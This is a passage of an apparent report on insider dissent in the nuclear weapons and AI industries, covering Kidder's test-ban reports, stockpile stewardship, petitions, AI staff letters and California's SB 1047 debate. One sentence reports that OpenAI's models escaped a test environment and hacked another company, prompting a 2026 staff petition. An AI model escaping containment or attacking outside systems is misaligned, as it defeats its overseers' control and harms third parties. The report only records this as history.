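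Some business figures outside the industry joined the campaign. Harold Willens, a wealthy Los Angeles businessman, had visited Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a Marine soon after the bombings. He chaired the campaign for California's freeze initiative, Proposition 12, which won about 52 per cent of the vote in November 1982. In *The Trimtab Factor* (1984) he urged other executives to get involved. A trimtab is a small flap that helps to turn a ship's rudder, and Willens believed that a fairly small number of business leaders could similarly change national policy. He argued that the arms race was not only dangerous but also a bad investment that damaged the economy.

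Willens brought money, contacts and respectability to the campaign. His support is evidence of division among the wealthy, which political opportunity theory would count as an opening, but it was not a split in the weapons industry. He had no warhead or missile contracts to lose and no special knowledge of whether the weapons would work.

Campaigners later tried to pressure a manufacturer from outside. In 1986 the group INFACT began a boycott of General Electric, which made light bulbs and refrigerators as well as parts for nuclear weapons. The company agreed to sell its aerospace business in 1992, and INFACT claimed a victory, although falling defence budgets had also made the business less attractive. Campaigners could not use the same tactic against the laboratories, which sold no household products.

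### How Livermore contained dissent

We might expect more of DeWitt's colleagues to have joined him if the reliability question was as uncertain as he believed. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had worked for the freeze campaign in San Francisco, spent time in Livermore in the late 1980s to learn why its scientists saw nuclear weapons so differently from him. He had no security clearance, so he relied largely on interviews and on what he saw of life in the town, including its churches.

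Hugh Gusterson reported in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) that weapons scientists held a wider range of political views than he had expected, and that many were liberals. They shared the belief that they built weapons to prevent war. New recruits learned to treat the moral question as one to settle privately, often before taking the job, and they seldom discussed it at work. Secrecy also separated them from friends and relatives who might have challenged them. On this account, the laboratory did not have to silence many people.

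Gusterson also saw nuclear tests as something like a rite of passage. A young designer who took a device from an idea to a successful explosion gained standing among colleagues and came to feel in control of a frightening technology. A physicist who claimed that tests were unnecessary was therefore questioning the experience that made his colleagues experts.

*Nuclear Rites* is a study of one laboratory by someone who had campaigned against its work, and it cannot show how many people privately agreed with DeWitt. It does suggest that public dissent is a poor measure of private doubt. It also helps to explain why Kidder, the next important dissenter, kept to technical questions, where he could disagree about reliability without asking his colleagues to reject deterrence.

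### Two reports from one laboratory

On 30 March 1987 Senator Edward Kennedy and five members of the House, including Les Aspin and Edward Markey, wrote to Batzel. They asked him to let Kidder study whether past problems showed that testing was necessary, or whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and rebuilding would be enough. Batzel agreed to give Kidder access to the material. He also asked George Miller, who headed Livermore's defence systems, to prepare a separate report.

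The members of Congress had found a way around the university's refusal. Kidder already had an insider's knowledge, and now he also had a request from Congress and access to the evidence. He explained in the foreword to *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder 1987) that the public version was an abridgement of a classified study.

The two reports appeared in October 1987 and reached opposite conclusions. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, wrote that one-third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems after they entered service. In three-quarters of these cases, testing had also revealed the problem. Two fairly recent warheads, the W68 and the W84, had produced smaller explosions than their designers predicted, and nobody could fully explain why.

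According to its abstract, Kidder's report *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987) reviewed 14 designs that supporters of testing often cited. Kidder concluded that their history had "little if any relevance" to the weapons in the 1987 stockpile. He thought those weapons were reliable and sturdy enough for engineers to rebuild without nuclear tests.

Both sides accepted that warheads had gone wrong, but they disagreed about what this implied for the future. Kidder had concluded in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, an earlier reply to a defender of testing, that the laboratories should identify and fix any weapons in the stockpile that were not thoroughly tested. Miller and his colleagues replied that there was "no such thing as a 'thoroughly tested' weapon", because designers could not afford to test every condition that a warhead might meet.

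Miller and colleagues conceded that engineers had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test, but attributed this to the judgement of people who had spent years testing. They thought that judgement might begin to fade within three to five years if testing stopped, as they believed it had during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Kidder answered that the government should prepare by funding a programme to ensure the country could maintain its weapons without tests.

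### From Kidder's report to the 1992 moratorium

Congress did not stop testing in 1987. Events in the Soviet Union did more than Kidder to keep the idea alive. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration would not join him. In July 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic instruments around the main Soviet test site before Gorbachev had cleared this with his colleagues. According to Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, when Gorbachev began to waver, his adviser Evgeny Velikhov told him that the Americans were already there.

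In *Not just Oppenheimer*, von Hippel (2024) recalls that the project immediately excited congressional supporters of a ban. A complete ban had been blocked in 1963 because the Soviet Union would not accept enough inspections, and now it was admitting American monitors without a treaty.

As verification became a weaker objection to a ban, supporters of testing put more emphasis on safety. An expert panel under the physicist Sidney Drell reported to Congress in 1990 that some warheads lacked modern protection against accidents. The main concern was that a crash or fire could set off the chemical explosives and scatter plutonium, as had happened in Spain in 1966. Making the warheads safer might require nuclear tests.

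Senators who favoured a ban turned to Kidder again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder* lists two studies, from July and December 1991. In the first, he estimated that bringing the rest of the stockpile up to modern safety standards would take 10 to 20 tests. He wrote the second after President Bush announced large cuts in nuclear weapons that autumn. Because Kidder had estimated how many tests safety would require, a law could allow for them before ending all testing.

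The House approved a one-year moratorium on nuclear testing by 237 votes to 167 on 4 June 1992, according to the League of Conservation Voters. Two months later the Senate considered a broader proposal from Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell. As printed in the Congressional Record, it would have stopped tests for nine months, then allowed at most 15 before a final end to testing on 30 September 1996. Most of the 15 had to involve warheads with newly installed safety features. Only one test a year could be for reliability, and only if the president certified that it was vital.

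The laboratories' case also reached the Senate, where Bennett Johnston read from a Livermore information sheet calling for "accident proof" weapons and tests to develop them. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported Exon's argument that an international ban on all testing was within reach if the United States showed leadership. The Senate approved the proposed halt in testing by 68 votes to 26.

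Bush signed the law very reluctantly that October. It was part of a spending bill that also paid for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in his home state of Texas, so a veto would have blocked the collider's funding too.

Kidder's work was useful to supporters of the moratorium. A former Navy nuclear planner cited him in the Los Angeles Times (1992) as an authority on keeping weapons reliable through inspection. The law's limit of 15 tests also falls within Kidder's estimate of 10 to 20. The sponsors may have taken the number from him, but the overlap does not prove it.

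It is less likely that Kidder decided the vote, since at least 21 of the 68 senators who voted for the proposal would have had to switch sides to defeat it. The House had passed test limits in the 1980s that failed in the Senate. The largest change since then was the collapse of the Soviet Union, and Russia had also stopped testing. The moratorium might have passed without Kidder, but he probably gave supporters some leverage over the terms of the law, because without him they would have found it harder to argue that 15 tests were enough.

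### The stewardship bargain

President Clinton took office in January 1993, and the laboratories soon asked his energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests. Six were for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. O'Leary had no background in nuclear weapons, and she astonished her staff by asking for a review first.

Von Hippel, who attended the meeting and opposed the tests, gives the most detailed account of it. He had suggested that O'Leary invite Kidder, who was by then retired. Miller presented Livermore's proposals, so O'Leary heard from the leaders of both rival reports of 1987.

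Kidder and von Hippel questioned whether the tests met the conditions in the law. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads, and the Navy had already rejected it because it could make the warheads heavier and larger. The laboratories did not appear to have a specific worry about any weapon's reliability.

Others at the meeting supported the tests for political reasons. Drell believed that without the tests, the administration would not win the directors' support for a comprehensive treaty, which the Senate would have to approve. Schlesinger, who had brought Agnew and Batzel to see Carter in 1978, wanted Britain to be able to test and thought the United States might as well test too.

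O'Leary was not convinced. As von Hippel remembers it, Al Narath, the director of Sandia, then told her in effect that the laboratories could agree with her if they received "as much funding for not testing" as they had for testing. Von Hippel wrote this down 26 years later, so the words may not be exact.

The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with O'Leary, but Clinton sided with her. On 3 July he announced that the arsenal was safe and reliable and that he would extend the moratorium. China tested that October, but the United States did not test in response.

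The Stockpile Stewardship Program, which Victor Reis of the Energy Department developed with the laboratories' leaders, replaced testing. Scientists would inspect ageing warheads, conduct experiments without nuclear explosions, and simulate explosions on powerful computers. A White House official enforced a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme and told budget officials to give the laboratories great freedom in spending it.

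Each director named the facilities his laboratory would need to support a ban. The most expensive was Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion building whose 192 lasers heat and crush tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel. Some people in the administration had thought Livermore was no longer necessary after the Cold War, and the project helped keep it open. No experiment at the facility released more fusion energy than the lasers delivered to the target until December 2022.

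The bargain resembled the safeguards that Kennedy gave the military in 1963, but this time the laboratories gave up nuclear explosions altogether. Miller and colleagues had already written in 1987 that a fusion research facility, better computers and larger non-nuclear experiments would soften the effect of further limits on testing. They wanted these along with more tests, but in 1993 the laboratories had to accept them as a substitute.

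The decision to forgo the 15 tests is the clearest example of leverage in this period. Critics of testing brought Kidder into the review, and officials used the disagreement to justify a decision that three senior members of the administration opposed. O'Leary would have found it much harder to reject the tests if every weapons expert in the room had supported them. Still, Clinton and the Democratic majorities in Congress already favoured a treaty, and the law set conditions that the laboratories would have struggled to meet anyway.

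Some of the dissenters disliked the result. They had argued that the country could stop testing without much difficulty, but the laboratories had instead obtained a large new research programme. In a 1997 article in *Nature*, Kidder argued that stewardship had serious flaws and that it would be better to rebuild proven weapons when necessary. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group based near Livermore, drew on his work and Garwin's to make the same case.

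### The directors' testimony and the 1999 vote

Clinton signed the comprehensive treaty in September 1996. The directors supported stewardship but did not claim that it was as good as testing. At a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs the following year (*Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, 1997), Senator Thad Cochran quoted Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, as saying that there was "no substitute for full-systems testing". Cochran also read out remarks that unnamed laboratory and department officials had made to his staff. One official hoped that the programme was good enough, and another was openly sceptical.

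Schlesinger testified at the same hearing that the government had asked the laboratories how to maintain confidence in the weapons if testing was forbidden. It had never asked how best to maintain confidence, he said, because the answer would have been to test them. He had statements from six laboratory directors who had called testing essential in the past, and he asked senators to consider why the testimony had changed. Senator Carl Levin had been more favourable in his opening statement, saying that the experts responsible for the programme had confidence in it, although he acknowledged that there were no guarantees.

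Both senators described the directors' position accurately. The directors thought stewardship would probably work, but they would not know for a decade or more. Supporters could quote them on the first point and opponents on the second. Senator Jon Kyl, who did most to organise the opposition, had already sent the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore written questions about the treaty.

The Senate finally held hearings in October 1999. John Browne of Los Alamos told the Armed Services Committee that he was confident in a fully funded programme but worried about budget shortfalls. Bruce Tarter of Livermore thought the programme had a good chance of success but was not certain. Paul Robinson of Sandia was the most doubtful and warned that other countries might cheat with very small tests.

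On 13 October the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass. According to von Hippel, Kyl had secretly persuaded fellow Republicans to commit in advance to voting against it, and the majority leader, Trent Lott, then gave supporters too little time to rouse the public. Opponents also doubted that the United States could detect cheating or that the treaty would stop other countries from acquiring weapons. Stronger testimony in its favour would probably not have won over enough senators to save the treaty.

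The bargain had secured the directors' cooperation in ending American tests, but not their full support for a permanent ban. By 1999 campaigners had little open disagreement among the directors to exploit, since all three accepted stewardship and had reservations about making the ban permanent. These reservations were more useful to the treaty's opponents, who needed only 34 votes to block it.

### Warheads without tests

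The laboratories have continued to certify the stockpile without nuclear explosions. According to von Hippel, most people in the weapons establishment had concluded by 2008 that the existing designs did not need sturdier replacements. Engineers had also increased the margin for error in the primaries by adding more deuterium-tritium mixture.

This record supports Bradbury, Mark, Garwin and Kidder over those who predicted that confidence would begin to fade within a few years. It does not show that Kidder's cheaper programme would have been enough, because the government spent heavily on stewardship throughout. By 2019 annual spending on nuclear weapons, adjusted for inflation, was well above its Cold War level, although the stockpile was about 80 per cent smaller.

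Without ratification, the American moratorium depends largely on each president's decision to continue it. In late 2025 President Trump called for a return to testing. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said that the government was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

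## Petitions, staff letters and surveys: what people inside each industry said

Only a few weapons scientists argued publicly against their own laboratories. Petitions and surveys can help show whether many colleagues agreed, but their value depends on who took part, because officials can dismiss a petition's signers as outsiders.

### Pauling's appeal, 1957 to 1958

On 17 July 1945, Leo Szilard and 68 other members of the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan (Gronlund 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). The petition was secret, so it could not rally public support, and it did not change the decision.

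In May 1957 Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, asked American scientists to support an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. More than 2,000 agreed within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine, and he made the appeal public on 3 June. He then sought signatures abroad, and on 15 January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition with 9,235 names, of which 2,875 were American. The total eventually reached 11,021, from 49 countries. Time pointed out that the petition did not mention inspection, the issue that later stalled negotiations for a complete ban.

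Nobody seems to have counted how many signers worked on nuclear weapons, but probably few did. The Harvard Crimson identified four signers from Harvard: a physicist, an astronomer, a biologist and a mathematician. A biologist could speak with authority about the harm from fallout, but not about whether the United States needed more tests. President Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence".

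The attack on Pauling's loyalty began within days of the appeal. Investigators planned to question him about a "Red Link", according to headlines from 6 June 1957 in a collection at Oregon State University. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee postponed his testimony until 1960, when it asked who had helped him gather signatures. *Anti-Test Campaign*, a newspaper report from June 1960, describes his refusal to say, because he expected the senators to punish his helpers. He risked a contempt citation, but the subcommittee never issued one. In March 1961 it accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias", according to *Pro-Soviet Bias* (The Press, 1961).

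Laboratory scientists whose jobs depended on a security clearance had even more reason than academics not to sign Pauling's petition. So even if few weapons scientists signed it, as seems likely, that is little evidence of what they privately thought.

Eisenhower announced the testing moratorium seven months after Pauling took his petition to the United Nations. The petition was part of the public pressure that preceded the announcement, but official records point more directly to the Soviet halt in testing, foreign opinion and Hans Bethe's technical panel. The petition was also more a protest by the wider scientific community than a sign of a split within the weapons industry.

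### The missile defence boycott, 1985 to 1986

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. Livermore worked on one of the proposed weapons, a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The programme began offering grants to universities in 1985, and Gronlund recalls its officials admitting that respected researchers would help them "sell something to Congress". She and other physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society.

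By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The organisers claimed that 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. Kogut later put the total at nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*.

The Pentagon responded much as Eisenhower had to Pauling. James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, told the Los Angeles Times that most signers worked in fields that were "not germane" (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). His colleagues had also received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in early 1986 and had money for only a tenth of them, so grants would have gone unclaimed only if the boycott had deterred more than nine in ten of those applicants.

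Laboratory staff could not easily join the boycott because they had little control over who paid for their work, and refusing the money might have meant resigning. Fourteen scientists (Anderson, Backus and colleagues, 1986) therefore wrote an open letter that only current or former staff of government and industrial laboratories could sign. It asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. One of the 14 was Carson Mark, the retired head of theory at Los Alamos, who had advised President Carter in 1978 that warheads could last without tests.

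More than 1,600 people had signed when the organisers sent the letter to Congress on 19 June 1986. Many of them worked on SDI research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. A later letter to The Scientist put the total at 2,100, from 81 laboratories. These figures don't separate weapons laboratories from civilian ones such as Bell Labs, so they don't show how many warhead designers signed. Other insiders supported SDI. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, joined a committee of around 90 scientists who favoured it.

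Congress gave SDI less money than Reagan wanted, and President Clinton ended the programme in 1993 before the government had deployed anything. Gronlund believes that expert opposition damaged the programme politically, although she has an obvious interest in the pledge's success. The programme's cost, the existing treaty against missile defences and the end of the Cold War also worked against it. The scientists may have influenced its budget somewhat, but the boycott did not deprive it of researchers.

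### The AI staff letters of 2024

Employees of AI companies first campaigned for permission to speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter about their right to warn the public. They complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, The Hill reported, and they asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk.

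On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. They argued that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could reasonably test for such dangers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so their current employees who signed were contradicting management over a specific restraint, and they risked more than the former employees did.

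Unlike Pauling's signers, these people had worked for the companies the bill would regulate, so Newsom could not dismiss them as outsiders. He still vetoed it 20 days later. The split within the industry therefore gave the bill's supporters no leverage over his decision.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

The largest staff petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. It argues that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that no company or country can safely slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to "deliberately pace" that research.

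The appeal asking Washington for a way to slow AI had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. By early October the total was 1,386.

The letter asks governments to prepare a way to slow AI development, but not to use it yet. This helped it attract people who disagreed about much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" that the world had to slow down to survive. A legislator could not assume from their support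 for the letter that either man would support a particular bill.

The signers were also a small minority of the workforce. On the day of the launch, Andrew Trask compared the list with employee numbers on LinkedIn. He counted 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9 per cent), according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher, later guessed that 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier company employees had signed. Both estimates depend on who counts as a frontier employee. LinkedIn totals include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher than Trask's percentages.

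Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI was more cautious, referring to a need for pacing "at some point in the future". Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Few if any xAI employees signed.

More than ten times as many people signed this petition as signed the SB 1047 letter, but that doesn't show an equal rise in willingness to defy employers. An Anthropic employee who signed in 2026 was agreeing with the chief executive. Signing also didn't commit anyone to supporting a law with costs or penalties. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the petition shows that some staff agreed with management on a general aim, and it gives little evidence of a split.

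### After the petition

In September Amodei called on the industry to pace AI development and offered outside safety evaluators greater access to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar on 12 September. These steps were voluntary, whereas the petition had asked the government to act. On 30 November Amodei was still urging Congress to let officials halt the development of dangerous models, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

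An Anthropic researcher resigned partly because of the July hack and issued dire warnings about AI. The resignation drew lawmakers' interest, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had coined "pacing", the term the petition made popular, and that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators.

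OpenAI denied firing the three safety researchers for raising concerns. A company statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI had suspected them of leaking secret model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

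Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Signing the petition does not by itself explain the dismissals, since OpenAI had endorsed it and 394 of its employees signed. But the true reason does not entirely determine how the dismissals affect other staff. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* argues that a company that had retaliated would have a strong incentive to deny it, so OpenAI's assurances cannot settle employees' doubts.

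### What a signature is worth

The petitions differed greatly in how many insiders they attracted and in how much they asked of those who signed.

| Document | Demand | Signatories | Inside the industry | What followed |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Pauling's petition, 1958 | A treaty to end nuclear tests | 9,235, later 11,021 | Unknown, probably few | Moratorium in 1958, with other strong causes |
| Missile defence pledge, 1986 | Refusal of SDI money | About 6,500 | Mostly academics outside the programme | Grants still had too many applicants |
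| Laboratory letter, 1986 | Exploratory research only | Over 1,600, later 2,100 | All laboratory staff, past or present, but many from civilian laboratories | Lower budgets than Reagan requested |
| SB 1047 letter, 2024 | Governor's signature on the bill | Over 100 | All, past or present | Veto |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Tools for slowing AI research | 1,134, later 1,386 | All | Company promises, but no new federal powers by 30 November |

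A long list of signatures shows that a view has support beyond a few well-known critics. A list of insiders can also make a demand more credible, because the signers know the work and may be hurt by the restraint they propose. Neither shows how strongly the signers hold the view. The missile defence pledge is the only document here whose signers promised to give something up, and many of them had no missile defence grant to lose.

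Signatures are also poor evidence of what people would do in a dispute. Someone who wants the US government to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development might still refuse to strike if their employer trained a model too quickly. A list of names doesn't show whether a petition influenced a decision, either.

### Surveys of AI researchers and physicists

People who did not sign a letter may have disagreed with it, feared the consequences of signing or never received it. A survey can reach some of them, although those who answer may still differ from those who don't.

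The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts between August and October 2024, recruiting them from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Sixty per cent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. The results describe only the people who answered, because Pew did not have a random sample of the profession.

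*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked more directly about slowing down. The survey, conducted in October 2023, drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, a response rate of about 15 per cent. It asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in pace affected all projects equally. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 38 per cent faster progress and 27 per cent the current pace.

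The respondents were therefore almost evenly divided, even though the question removed the worry that a competitor would gain by continuing at full speed. Both surveys predate the events that prompted the 2026 petition. Public opinion was less divided by October 2026, when almost two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly, according to a poll reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. No reliable recent survey has asked staff at the frontier developers the same question.

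The most comparable surveys from the nuclear side are about missile defence. In 1986 the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. They opposed deploying SDI systems by 62 per cent to 23 and testing them by 49 to 43, but supported basic laboratory research by 77 to 21. The laboratory letter's demand for exploratory research was therefore closer to the majority view than the university pledge to refuse all funding.

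A poll by the retired physicist William Shurcliff shows how a survey can exaggerate agreement. He wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States and told them that SDI was "doomed to failure". Only 530 replied, and they opposed the programme by 461 to 20. Some of the difference from the other poll may reflect the Academy's distinguished membership, but Shurcliff's letter also gave members who disagreed with him little reason to reply. *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*, in The Scientist, reports a separate Cornell survey of 663 Academy members in relevant fields, in which 78 per cent strongly doubted that the system could be made "survivable" and cost-effective.

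None of these polls sampled employees of the weapons laboratories, so they cannot show whether Norris Bradbury spoke for most of his Los Alamos staff, as he claimed in 1963.

### Whether AI staff have more bargaining power

AI researchers can change employers more easily than warhead designers could. Frontier developers compete for the same people, whereas only two laboratories designed warheads and the same university ran both. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. In his experience, the other companies soon become more interested in those practices. But thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there.

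Moving to a competitor also removes a critic from the company that most needs criticism. By May 2024, eight people known for their safety concerns had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI then disbanded the team responsible for controlling future systems. The departures embarrassed OpenAI but left fewer people inside to object.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. Many threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. Hardly any weapons laboratory scientists could have made a comparable threat. But the OpenAI staff used their collective power to restore a chief executive, and no similar majority has threatened to leave over a restraint. They also had a financial reason to act, since the crisis had endangered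 a planned sale of employee shares. Several of the company's most safety-conscious employees apparently did not sign.

SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing staff responsible for safety who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. It does not give employees a general right to share company secrets with journalists or outside researchers. This limit matters because safety staff increasingly work with outside evaluators, and OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers was partly about such contacts.

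Weapons scientists faced a stricter rule, since they could go to prison for revealing classified information. Yet Hugh DeWitt criticised Livermore in print while he worked there, and Ray Kidder obtained secret evidence for his report after members of Congress asked the laboratory to cooperate. If a legislator wanted to see an AI employee's work, the employee would currently depend much more on the company's permission.

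Employees paid in shares can lose money by dissenting. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise the company after leaving in 2024. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may eventually make its employees more independent by letting them sell their shares. Until they sell, a pause in development could reduce their wealth. Weapons scientists received salaries and had no comparable personal stake in the next test, although their laboratory's budget depended on testing.

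Automation could further weaken AI staff's bargaining position. If AI systems take over most research, a company will lose less when a researcher refuses to work. People who can detect dangerous behaviour in those systems may remain valuable, but there may be few of them. In the weapons laboratories, by contrast, the end of testing made the government more dependent on experts' judgement, and the laboratory directors used that dependence to secure money for the stewardship programme. AI staff have better outside job offers than weapons scientists had, but they have not yet used those offers to win a binding restraint.

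## Legislative files: company positions on SB 1047 and SB 53

A letter from a company's chief executive commits the company in a way that a staff petition does not, and California's legislative files contain many such letters. Committee analyses list the organisations for and against each bill, and successive versions of a bill show what changed after a company complained. These files let us date a company's position and compare what it asked for with what it got. They don't record private meetings, and a legislator who adopted a company's suggestion may have had other reasons for doing so.

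### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Legislators amended it five times in the Senate and five times in the Assembly, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, so a company's position on one version did not necessarily apply to the next.

The final version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the main duties when it considered the successor bill:

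- Before training a model, the developer had to adopt safety and cybersecurity measures and be able to shut the model down completely.
- Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable "critical harms", such as mass casualties, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- An independent auditor had to check that the developer was complying.
- Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to find out whether customers intended to train a covered model.

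Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused serious harm, or imminently threatened to, could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for the first offence and $30 million for the next.

Anthropic (2024) pointed out that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already voluntarily adopted safety plans like those in the bill, and that 16 companies had promised in May 2024 to publish theirs. The dispute was mainly about whether the state should judge the plans, and how far a developer should be held responsible for what other people did with its model.

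On the second question, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever use the engine in a dangerous product. Someone could retrain a model on weapons data the original developer had left out, and the developer might still be liable. Anthropic compared AI systems with laptops instead. A court would not blame a manufacturer if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable precautions.

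Anthropic's argument is weaker for models that anyone can download, because users may be able to remove the safety training. This helps explain why Meta, which released its models for download, objected so strongly to liability.

### How the opposition formed

The trade associations objected first. On 26 March 2024, CalChamber (2024) and its partners told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the federal government was already handling AI safety appropriately. In May the AI Alliance, launched by IBM and Meta, raised concerns about the burden on open models. Few legislators seem to have shared these concerns. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, and two Assembly committees then approved it 8–0 and 9–1.

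Meta publicly attacked the bill in June. Rob Sherman, one of its privacy executives, wrote that it "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for situations they could not prevent. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reported that this was the first time Meta had spoken out about state AI regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Sherman also complained that the bill would require developers "to meet standards that don't exist".

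An Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis described Meta's position more mildly than Meta's own letter did. It listed Meta as having "concerns", Google as opposed unless the bill was amended and IBM as fully opposed, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. By August, CalMatters (2024) counted both Google and Meta as opponents. The Markup (2024) noted that Microsoft, Meta and Google wrote little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers.

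Some critics wanted to amend the bill rather than defeat it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support openly available software and models, wrote on 8 August that they shared its aims but it needed changes to avoid harming open-source developers. The argument with venture capital investors was much angrier, and Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

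OpenAI declared its opposition late, on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models. He said that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts (OpenAI (2024)). He also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. OpenAI supported several bills in Congress, including one to back the new US AI Safety Institute, and offered to help states with narrower problems such as deepfakes.

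Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, since Kwon mentioned the safety plans and the proposed oversight board only to argue that federal agencies should handle such dangers. Wiener could not have met that objection with an amendment, because Kwon objected to California regulating frontier models at all.

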